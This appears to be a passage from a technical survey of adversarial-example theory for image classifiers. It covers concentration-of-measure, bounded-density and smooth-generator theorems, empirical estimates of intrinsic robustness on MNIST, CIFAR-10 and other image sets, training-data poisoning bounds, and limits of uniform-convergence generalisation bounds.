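For the sphere, Aubrun and colleagues' bound is α(b) ≤ ½ · e^(−nb²/2). With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, more than half the points are within 0.125 of an error, and 99% are within 0.25. Gilmer and colleagues' limit of 0.10 for the mean distance is tighter because it uses the exact shape of the worst set.

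The general theorem covers more distributions but has weaker constants. Mahloujifar and colleagues list several families it applies to, including Gaussian distributions, the solid cube and ball, random orderings of a list, and every distribution with independent coordinates. For independent coordinates in general, the distance is the number of coordinates the attacker changes.

Diochnos and colleagues had already worked out one such case with good constants. Suppose an input consists of n independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sets that grow least then each consist of all strings that differ from some fixed string in at most a certain number of places. The number of places where a random input differs from the fixed string has standard deviation √n/2, so an error set of this form with probability 1% starts about 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.17√n bits, from the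 average. For n = 10,000, where two random inputs differ in about 5000 bits, changing 117 bits is enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and changing 234 is enough for 99% of them.

These theorems use the error-region definition, so the adversarial examples they guarantee are real mistakes. They assume that the error rate is above zero and that the distribution satisfies concentration, which a distribution with two well-separated clusters doesn't.

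### The same theorem applied to training data

Mahloujifar and colleagues also used concentration to study an attacker who tampers with the training set instead of the input. They treat a training set of m independently drawn examples as one random point with m independent coordinates, each a labelled example. The distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ.

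Choose any bad outcome of training, such as a model that misclassifies one particular image, and let δ be the probability that an ordinary random training set produces it. Those training sets form a set of probability δ. Concentration then implies that most other training sets are close to one of them. For any γ, an attacker who replaces at most

√(m · ln(1/(δγ)))

examples can make the bad outcome happen with probability at least 1 − γ. Every replacement example has a correct label.

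With a million examples and δ = γ = 1%, this is about 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data. With 1,000 examples it is 96, or nearly 10%. The number grows as √m, so the fraction the attacker has to replace shrinks as the training set grows.

The premise of independent coordinates is much more plausible here than for images, because many training sets consist of examples drawn more or less independently, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly related. But the theorem applies only when the learning algorithm is deterministic and the attacker sees the whole training set before changing it. It proves that suitable replacements exist without giving an efficient way to find them, and it gives no guarantee if the bad outcome never happens with untampered data.

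### Bounded density, with no errors needed

Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem that applies even to a perfect classifier. On the sphere, it has two premises:

1. The density of class c is nowhere more than V_c times the uniform density. A class spread evenly over a fraction q of the sphere has V_c = 1/q.
2. The classifier labels every point of the sphere, and the region R that it labels c covers at most half of it. When there are several classes, at most one can violate this.

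A random point of class c is then either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The proof applies the bound for half the sphere to the complement of R. Only points outside the ε-expansion of that complement are safe, and their probability under the class distribution is at most V_c times their probability under the uniform measure.

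For n = 3072 and a class that fills half the sphere, 99% of its points are misclassified or within 0.056 of a point with another label. If the class fills a millionth of the sphere, the distance rises to 0.108. The density bound can therefore be very loose, as long as it doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension. If the class fills a fraction e^(−an) of the sphere, the guarantee is vacuous for ε below about √(2a), which equals the sphere's radius of 1 when a = 0.5.

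Images fit more naturally into a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem there, in which U_c is the highest density of class c and the uniform density is 1. They state the probability as at least 1 − U_c · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, traced the proof and corrected the exponent:

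1 − U_c · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The correction matters because the printed version is false for some sets. For example, if we cut the cube in half perpendicular to its main diagonal and expand one half by a distance of 2, the expanded half misses about 2 × 10^(−12) of the cube in thousands of dimensions, twice what the printed formula allows.

For a class that fills half the cube, ε = 1 gives a probability of at least 98.6%, while two random points in a 3072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart. But mild limits on every pixel can make the bound useless. If each pixel of a class varies over only half its range, U_c is 2^3072 and the bound is vacuous until ε exceeds 26, which is more than the distance between two random points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes do occupy exponentially small regions.

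The guarantee also depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. Many studies limit the largest change to any single pixel. Under that limit, changing every pixel by up to 0.03 expands the half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5 to only 53% of the cube, whatever the dimension. The guarantee does carry over to the sphere, because no coordinate changes by more than the distance moved. If the attacker may instead change a few pixels by any amount, changing 128 of the 3072 values is enough for 99% of a class with U_c = 1.

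Shafahi and colleagues describe several ways a classifier might resist attack besides a very high density. A classifier might refuse to label most of the cube, though an attacker could then push inputs into the region where it refuses. Adversarial examples might also exist but take too much computation to find.

Their theorem in effect uses the corrupted-instance definition, since it compares the new label with the class the point came from. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count it as prediction change, which is the same thing for a correctly classified point.) It can therefore apply to a classifier that never errs, but the change it guarantees need not be a mistake. For example, if two classes each fill half the cube, a perfect classifier changes its answer exactly where the true label changes.

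### Smooth generators with Gaussian input

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator g produces each image from a latent vector z of k independent standard Gaussian numbers, instead of making assumptions about the density of images. Image generators of that period worked this way. They also assumed that g is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.

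Suppose no label covers more than half of the probability. For each label, the latent vectors whose images receive a different label have probability at least one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most latent vectors are within a few units of that set, and so most images are within a few multiples of L of an image with a different label. The probability that a change of length η is enough is at least

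1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L this is 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues compare it with the typical length of an image. If we scale the images so that this length is √k, like that of the latent vector, a change of 2L is relatively small when L is much smaller than √k. With L = 1, it is 20% of an image's length when k = 100 and 2% when k = 10,000.

The guarantee gets stronger with more classes, because each class is smaller and its images have less room to be far from the other classes. A change of length L is enough to alter the classification of at least 68% of images when there are two equally likely classes, 89% when there are ten and 98% when there are a thousand.

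Fawzi and colleagues drew two further consequences:

- Two accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. If they disagree on at most 1% of images, and no label covers more than 49%, a single change of length 3L or less changes the answer of both for more than 96% of images. This offers one explanation of why attacks designed for one network often work on another.
- The changed image in the theorem is itself a possible output of the generator. An attacker who may use any image at all can do better, but not by much against the best classifiers. If each input gets the label of the nearest image that the generator can produce, the distance to a change of label is at least half of what it is among generated images.

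The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, which doesn't depend on true labels, so it applies to any way of dividing images into groups, including how people do it. If natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, tiny changes would alter how people classify most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no generator of that kind can describe natural images. An accurate generator might instead need, for example, a separate smooth piece for each class, with jumps between them.

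The 2018 results also leave much of the vulnerability unexplained. For a generator with k = 100 trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem implied that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to alter the classification of at least a quarter of images. For the most robust of the three networks tested, a change of 0.2% was enough, so the theorem does not rule out classifiers about 50 times as robust as that one.

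### What each theorem assumes

| Theorem | Inputs | Classifier | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error rate above zero | Error region |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above zero | Error region |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of bounded density on a sphere or cube | Labels every point, with the class's region at most half | Corrupted instance |
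| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of a Gaussian vector | No label above half of the probability | Prediction change |

Gilmer and colleagues study data on a sphere, where concentration is guaranteed, so their conclusion requires only a nonzero error rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues also need a nonzero error rate, but they assume concentration, which a given dataset may or may not satisfy. Shafahi and colleagues replace the error-rate condition with bounded density, which ensures that a class can't be confined to the small part of the space far from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues rely on the smoothness of the generator, which carries concentration over from the latent vectors to the images.

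The theorems apply equally to neural networks, lookup tables and human judges, so they can't explain why one kind of classifier is more fragile than another on the same data.

### Why random noise rarely fools the same classifier

Even when almost every input is close to an error, slight noise rarely causes a mistake, because a random step almost never points towards the nearby error.

Suppose an input is at distance ε from a flat decision boundary, so the shortest harmful step has length ε. A random step of length δ typically moves the input only δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. A random step therefore has to be √n times as long to typically cover the distance ε, which is 55 times as long for n = 3072. Even a step of that length crosses the boundary only about one time in six, since half of all random steps lead away from it.

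Shorter random steps succeed far less often. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that a random point in the ball of radius δ around the input crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3072 and noise ten times as long as the harmful step, this is one in ten million.

They also trained a small image network to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and used its gradient to look for a small harmful change to each test image. They found one for about 90% of the images. They then tried 2000 random changes per image, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the harmful one, and counted the images for which at least one random change altered the label. The table compares the results with the maximum possible with a flat boundary.

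| Length of noise, relative to the harmful change | Flat boundary, at most | Measured on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Practically zero | 0.17% |
| 5 times | Practically zero | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 0.02% | 41% |

Random noise was much less effective than the directed attack, as expected from the theory, but the networks were far more sensitive to noise than they would be if the boundary were flat. The boundary may curve towards the image, and the gradient search may have missed a shorter harmful change, in which case the noise was longer relative to the shortest harmful change than the table suggests. On Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes with 784 values each), however, noise ten times as long as the directed change altered the label of only 57% of images, compared with about 99% expected for a flat boundary.

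The directed attack worked on 94% of images for ResNet50 and 97% for VGG19, two larger networks trained on ImageNet. Noise ten times as long worked on 2.5% and 1.4%, respectively. These networks date from the mid-2010s, but directed attacks still succeed. In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested a set of networks that included several with current defences. They found that typical pixel changes of 0.001 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, were usually enough for an attack to succeed.

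Sutton and colleagues use a second model to show that the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attack depends on typical inputs having some margin. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, and the classifier's boundary lies exactly between them. If the halves touch, a typical point is only about 1/√n from the boundary. Noise of length δ moves it by about δ/√n perpendicular to the boundary, so the dimension cancels out. In high dimensions the probability that noise changes the label is about arctan(δ)/π, which is 15% for δ = 0.5. If we pull the halves apart so that every point is at least 0.05 from the boundary, then for n = 3072 the probability falls below one in ten million. A small margin protects almost completely against noise, but an attacker needs a step only slightly longer than the margin.

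Testing with noise can therefore make a fragile classifier look safe. Sutton and colleagues also tried noise as a defence, but networks trained on very noisy CIFAR-10 images lost a lot of accuracy and were not significantly harder to attack.

They conclude that methods that use random noise to detect or defend against attacks need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is true of methods that wait for a noisy copy to receive a different label, but not of randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If each noise coordinate has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome. Estimating p takes the same number of samples in any dimension, but the noise has length about σ√n, so for a given p the guarantee shrinks relative to the noise as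 n grows. With p = 99% and n = 3072, the guarantee covers changes up to 2.33σ, about 4% of the noise's length of roughly 55σ.

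## Whether real image data satisfy the assumptions of the adversarial-example theorems

The theorems guarantee that almost every input lies close to a misclassified one if the data concentrate, have bounded density or come from a smooth generator. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions on image datasets since 2018. Real images fail both by a wide margin, yet networks trained on them are still easy to attack.

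### Early checks on handwritten digits

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues searched for a set that contains about 1% of the MNIST handwritten digits and is as far as possible from the others. They found a half-space at an average distance of 6.59. A trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was on average only 1.3 away, about five times closer than errors that rare have to be. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, trained networks had come close to the theoretical limit.

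The half-space can be so far away because digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Along a direction with standard deviation σ, a half-space of probability 1% is about 2.33σ from a typical point, so a distance of 6.59 corresponds to a σ of about 2.8. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so if the variance were the same in every direction, σ could be at most 0.5 and the distance at most about 1.2.

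Shafahi and colleagues used the same digits to test whether dimension itself makes a classifier fragile. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so b = 4 raises the dimension from 784 to 12,544.

Enlarging images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies multiplies every distance between them by b. If a classifier for the small digits resists all changes up to length ε on some image, we can classify the enlarged image by averaging each block and applying the same classifier. Averaging reduces the length of any change by a factor of at least b, so the new classifier resists changes up to bε. Any classifier for the large digits also works on the small ones if we enlarge them first. The best possible robustness, relative to the length of an image, is therefore the same at every size.

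Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution, not the dimension, is the main cause of susceptibility. Their theorem is consistent with this. The enlarged digits lie in a 784-dimensional subspace with zero volume, so their density has no finite bound and the theorem does not apply to them. But a higher-resolution photograph contains new detail, which an enlarged digit does not, so this example cannot settle what happens with real photographs.

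### Estimating concentration from a sample

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for estimating a dataset's concentration function h(α, ε), the smallest probability that a set of probability at least α can have after it is expanded to include every point within distance ε. The intrinsic robustness is 1 − h(α, ε), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than ε from every error of a classifier whose error rate is at least α.

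It is hard to test whether image data concentrate because we have only a sample of images and there are far too many sets to search. If we allowed sets of any shape, we could pick 5% of the sampled images and take a tiny region around each. In high dimensions images rarely have close neighbours, so expanding these regions would take in hardly any other sampled images, and every dataset would appear not to concentrate.

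Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only families of sets simple enough for a measurement on one sample to carry over to another. The sets' expansions must also be simple. When they tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training and test images differed widely.

For attacks that can change each pixel by only a limited amount, they took the error set to be everything outside T boxes, which keeps the errors away from the areas where most images are. To place the boxes, they ranked the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the images in the densest areas into clusters, and drew a box around each cluster. They proved that the best set of this kind gives the true value of h in the limit as T grows, provided the sample has at least T⁴ images.

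For any set the search finds, h is at most the probability of that set's expansion. A small estimate therefore shows that the data do not concentrate much, but a large one may only mean that the search missed a set whose expansion has lower probability.

On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255 (about 3% of its range), the best set found grew from 5.9% of the test images to 18.1%, so the estimated intrinsic robustness was about 82%. A network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, among the most robust of its time, misclassified 12.7% of images without an attack and 53% under attack. A set that started at about 12.7% of the images grew to an estimated 29%. On MNIST, the network misclassified 10.7% of images under attack, and the estimated size of the expanded set was 8.3%, which suggested that the network was almost as robust as the data allowed.

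### Searching among half-spaces

In 2021, Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces and found sets that grow much less. Half-spaces are the sets that grow least for a Gaussian distribution, and the distance from a point to a half-space has an exact formula.

Suppose the edge of the half-space is the plane ⟨w, x⟩ = c, where w has length 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ can change by at most

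ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

A good half-space therefore needs a direction w along which images vary a lot compared with the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Average brightness is one example. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.03 changes the average brightness by at most 0.03, while photographs differ in brightness by much more.

Prescott and colleagues started with the directions of largest variance, raised their coordinates to various powers to change how evenly the weight was spread, and kept the half-space that grew least. To check the method, they applied it to 30,000 samples from an isotropic Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the answer is known. The table compares the two methods on data that the search had not used.

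| Data | Share in the error set | Largest change per coordinate | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 784 | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% (exact: 26.0%) |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |

The shares in the second column are targets, and some of the sets found were slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, the half-space grew from 5.2% to 6.3%. On a bell curve, this growth corresponds to moving the half-space's edge by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

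These results raised the estimated intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 from about 82% to above 93%. The estimate can't go much higher, because a classifier that is wrong on 5% of images can be robust on at most 95%. On MNIST, the 2018 network had seemed to match the limit, but it failed on 10.7% of attacked images, and the new estimate of the limit is below 2%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these image sets.

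The calculation for CIFAR-10 supports that conclusion with respect to geometry, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier with 93% robustness. The estimate uses a classifier that is correct on every image outside the half-space and wrong on every image inside it, so building it requires knowing the correct labels in advance.

### Errors on ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans, two of the researchers behind the earlier estimates, objected in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that the method ignores labels. It gives the same estimate however we label the images, although some labellings are much harder to learn than others.

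They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The half-space that grows least lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the boundary between the classes. If the centres are 20 units apart, the standard deviation is 1 and the error rate is 1%, the edge of this half-space is about 12 units from the boundary. A classifier with this error set would be wrong only on the inputs that are easiest to classify, whereas real classifiers tend to make mistakes on ambiguous ones.

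To account for this, Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labelled each image. They defined the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" and 25% choose "dog", the image's label uncertainty is 0.55. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average for the whole test set was below 0.1.

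Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, this time requiring the error set to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For an error rate of 8%, the estimated intrinsic robustness under the 8/255 limit fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

Of the network's 34% failure rate, eight points are errors that occur without any attack, two come from concentration according to the half-space estimate, and up to eight more come from the requirement that errors fall on ambiguous images. That leaves 16 points unexplained. The unexplained part may be larger, because a search of this kind shows only that the limit on accuracy under attack is at least 82%, the figure Zhang and Evans treat as the most one can hope for. Networks have since improved, and one from 2023 reached 71% under the same limit on the attack.

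Zhang and Evans also tested whether a classifier could avoid some failures by declining to answer. When one robust network skipped the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The best possible choice of 2% would have raised it to 60.7%. Most of the network's failures were still on images that people find easy to label.

### Localized classes

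Because the estimated concentration is low, the theorem about error sets doesn't imply that small changes can fool every classifier on these image sets. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked more generally what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist.

Their answer uses localized distributions, which have nearly all of their probability in a region of exponentially small volume. A class in n dimensions is localized with exponent a if this region has volume at most C · e^(−an), for some constant C. Pal and colleagues call these distributions "concentrated", but the property is different from concentration of measure.

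If a classifier resists changes of length ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must be localized with exponent ε. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be. The proof assumes that the images lie in the unit ball:

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels k, and let S be the set of points whose whole ε-ball lies in R. Points of class k that are robustly classified belong to S.
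2. The ε-expansion of S lies in R. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of the volume of R is at least the n-th root of the volume of S plus ε times the n-th root of the volume of the unit ball.
3. R is no larger than the unit ball, so the volume of S is at most (1 − ε)^n times the volume of R. This is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of R.

For n = 3072 and ε = 0.1, S has less than 10^(−140) of the volume of R. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because shrinking the radius of a 3072-dimensional ball by 10% also removes nearly all its volume. Pal and colleagues also assume that every image stays at least ε inside the unit ball, which alone confines the data to a fraction (1 − ε)^n of the ball's volume. So localization by itself is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

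The classes must also be far enough apart, since two localized classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class k has a set S_k that contains nearly all its probability, and almost none of that probability lies within 2ε of another class's set. The classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k. If a point of S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, a change of length ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from all the others, so its label stays the same.

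They also constructed a distribution on the unit sphere to show how localization avoids the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. Class 1 occupies a cap that extends 0.1 from a chosen pole, and its density rises so steeply towards the pole that the distance of a random point from the pole is uniform between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper bound, so the theorem's guarantee is vacuous. A flat cut at the edge of the cap separates the classes, and a change of length 0.01 can push only 10% of class 1 across it. In high dimensions, almost no points of class 2 are that close to the edge, because most are near the equator.

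Pal and colleagues infer that natural image classes are localized, because people recognise images robustly and, by the first theorem, any robust classifier requires localization. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their second theorem gives a way to train a robust classifier only in special cases. For images near a few low-dimensional flat subspaces, one for each class, they built a classifier whose regions of guaranteed robustness are polyhedra instead of balls. On MNIST it resisted some changes that defeated randomised smoothing.

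### Images at higher resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly and examined how it changes with resolution. They used three collections:

- VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB contains 17,411 images made by 10 AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

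They reduced each image to several sizes, so the subject stayed the same while the dimension changed. For each class they found the directions along which its images vary, drew the smallest box with sides in those directions that contained every image in the sample, and calculated its volume. The exponent is

λ = −ln(volume)/n.

The average side of the box, as a geometric mean, is then e^(−λ). The table gives the average exponent over all classes.

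| Image set | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the average side of the box falls from 0.45 at 32 × 32 to 0.05 at 96 × 96. A box with sides like that in 27,648 dimensions has a volume of about 10^(−34,900).

This makes the corrected cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous for these images. If a class lies in a box of volume e^(−λn), its density must be at least e^(λn) somewhere. The factor e^(−πε²) in the bound offsets this density only if ε² exceeds λn/π, which means a root-mean-square pixel change above √(λ/π). For VegSeed, that is about 0.5 at 32 × 32 and 0.96 at 96 × 96. A change that large would destroy most images, and actual attacks need far smaller ones.

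The exponents are rough estimates. To measure volume in 27,648 dimensions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed more images per class than dimensions, but a VegSeed class has only 300. They made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The exponents therefore reflect variation added by these operations as well as variation within the class.

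Even 30,000 independent images would make the box too thin in its narrowest directions, because that is barely more than the number of dimensions. If the data were Gaussian, this effect would add about 0.4 to the exponent at 96 × 96 but only 0.03 at 32 × 32. It could account for about a sixth of the measured rise on VegSeed.

The box may also miss much of the class. A new image has a 2 in 30,001 chance of falling outside the sample's range along any one direction fixed in advance. Across 27,648 directions, this averages 1.8 directions per image, so most new images would probably fall outside the box. But the box includes corners where no images occur, which makes the estimated volume too large. Even with these errors, the bound is probably vacuous for a typical pixel change of 0.01, because an exponent of only about 0.0003 is enough to make it so.

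Most of the localization is common to all the images in a set. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treated all of VegSeed as a single class, the exponent at 96 × 96 was 2.31, compared with an average of 2.91 for individual classes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and higher resolution adds pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Enlarged digits are an extreme case, since they have zero volume but are no easier to classify robustly. Measuring the gaps between classes would tell us more, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable for real images.

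### Attacks on 192 networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on three image sets, each at 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. For each set and size, they combined four network designs with four treatments: no defence, training on attacked images, JPEG compression and noise removal. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared pixel change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

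On Food-30 and ResynthDB, the change per pixel needed to fool a network fell as images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, for every combination of design and defence. The table shows the most robust network at each size, with the mean squared change converted into two other measures.

| Image set | Root-mean-square pixel change, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 | Total length of the change, 64 × 64 | Same, 400 × 400 |
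|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total length of the change rose because the 400 × 400 images have 39 times as many values. Pixel change is the fairer measure when image size varies, since the length of the image itself also grows with the number of pixels. But whether the larger images count as easier to attack depends on the measure.

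For the enlarged digits, the best possible robustness per pixel does not depend on image size. If the classes had bounded density in the cube, the cube theorem would guarantee a successful change of fixed total length at every size, so the mean squared pixel change could fall by a factor of 39. In the experiments it fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB, between these two cases.

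The averaging argument also applies here. A 256 × 256 network could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and then use the 64 × 64 network. An attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel to fool it as to fool the 64 × 64 network. On VegSeed, fooling the most robust 64 × 64 network required about nine times the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust 256 × 256 network. So, if the small images are block averages of the large ones, geometry doesn't force the loss of robustness between those sizes. The experiments shrank the images with bilinear interpolation, which is similar to block averaging but not identical. The averaging network would be less accurate on unattacked images, as the networks for small images typically were.

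Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. In the uniform cube, if the target label's region has volume V, expanding it by a distance of √(ln(1/V)/π) covers at least half the cube. For a region that fills one fifteenth of the cube, this distance is 0.93 in any dimension. The extra distance needed to reach a chosen label should therefore become relatively small as n grows.

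On VegSeed, the mean squared change needed to produce a chosen label averaged 3.8 times that needed to produce any wrong label at 64 × 64, and 2.25 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 between the two smallest sizes but was 3.9 at the largest. The theorem about chosen labels also requires bounded density, which these images lack, so it can't explain the pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the image distributions or the design of neural networks is mainly responsible.

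### The inputs that a network accepts

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed studying the network instead of the data. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the image to raise the network's confidence until it passed 90%.

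They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first is the effective number of dimensions k, calculated with the same formula used for the spread of cosines for anisotropic vectors. The second uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In a d-dimensional set, this ratio exceeds r with probability r^(−d), so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. With too few samples, the estimate is too low.

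The set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072, while real photographs of a single class had about 10. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values, a standard network's set had more than 130,000 effective dimensions, and the photographs had about 20. CLIP's set had more than 135,000 even for a prompt of random letters.

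Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a high-dimensional set fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They calculated this for a d-dimensional ellipsoid in n-dimensional space. The n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contribute (n − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. For n = 3072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

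But the ellipsoid doesn't explain why real adversarial changes are so small. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7. The standard network has no robust accuracy even against changes of that size.

In tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise was farther from those sets. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 effective dimensions. Most samples from the sets looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable, including horses, dogs and deer from sets with 80 to 140 effective dimensions. The pattern also held on ImageNet.

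This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sampling method links robustness to effective dimension. Uniform noise has 3,072 effective dimensions and a total variance of 256. A small change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples remain close to the original noise and their effective dimension must be high. Robust networks require larger changes, which leave less of the noise. If the search started from images of a single random colour, which vary in only three directions, and a change of length 1 were enough to make the same fragile network confident, the samples would have about three effective dimensions.

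A set can also have high effective dimension but very little volume. A cube with sides of 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions has all 3,072 effective dimensions but a volume of 10^(−6144). The sets of images that a network assigns to each class with more than 90% confidence can't overlap, so the ten CIFAR-10 sets fill on average at most a tenth of the space each. A set doesn't have to be large to be close to most images, just as a set covering a millionth of a high-dimensional sphere is close to almost every point on it.

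The comparison with people has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the inputs that a network classifies as a cat with photographs of cats, but people would also see a cat in those photographs with faint noise added. Since the noise can vary independently in every pixel, the set of images that people would call a cat also extends in all 3,072 directions. In a like-for-like comparison, people would label the same kinds of altered images as the network does.

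## Generalisation bounds and the volume of solutions in weight space

A classifier with a tiny error rate can still be wrong at points very close to typical inputs. Such errors can also defeat learning theory's standard method of proving that a trained model will work on new data.

### Uniform convergence

A classifier's training error is the share of its N training examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. If we fix a classifier before drawing the examples, its training error is an average of N independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

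√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

which is 0.7 percentage points for N = 60,000 and δ = 1%.

Training picks the classifier after seeing the examples, so this bound does not apply. Uniform convergence avoids the problem by bounding the gap for every candidate at once. With M candidates, the union bound replaces 2/δ with 2M/δ. A billion candidates raise the bound only to 1.5 percentage points, because M enters through its logarithm. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has about 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The bound is then 13.6, which is vacuous because the gap is never more than 1.

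Researchers have tried to fix the method by counting only the candidates that training is likely to produce, such as networks whose weights stay close to their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two published bounds of this type on five-layer networks trained on MNIST. As the number of training examples N grew, the test error fell roughly as N^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as N^0.68. Training updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

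To find out whether a better choice of candidates could help, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the tightest possible version of the method. They discard an unlikely fraction δ of all training sets and keep only the classifiers that the learning algorithm produces from the rest. The bound is the largest gap between the test error of any of these classifiers and its error on any remaining training set.

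### A training set moved to the other sphere

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that even this version can fail, using Gilmer and colleagues' task of telling two concentric spheres apart. They used radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1000 dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, until it classified 99% of them with a wide margin. Its test error was small and fell roughly as 1/√N.

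They then built a second dataset S′ from the training set S. They moved each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and gave it the correct label for its new position. The network misclassified all of S′, and this makes the bound vacuous:

1. A uniform point on one sphere becomes a uniform point on the other after rescaling, so S′ has the same distribution as S.
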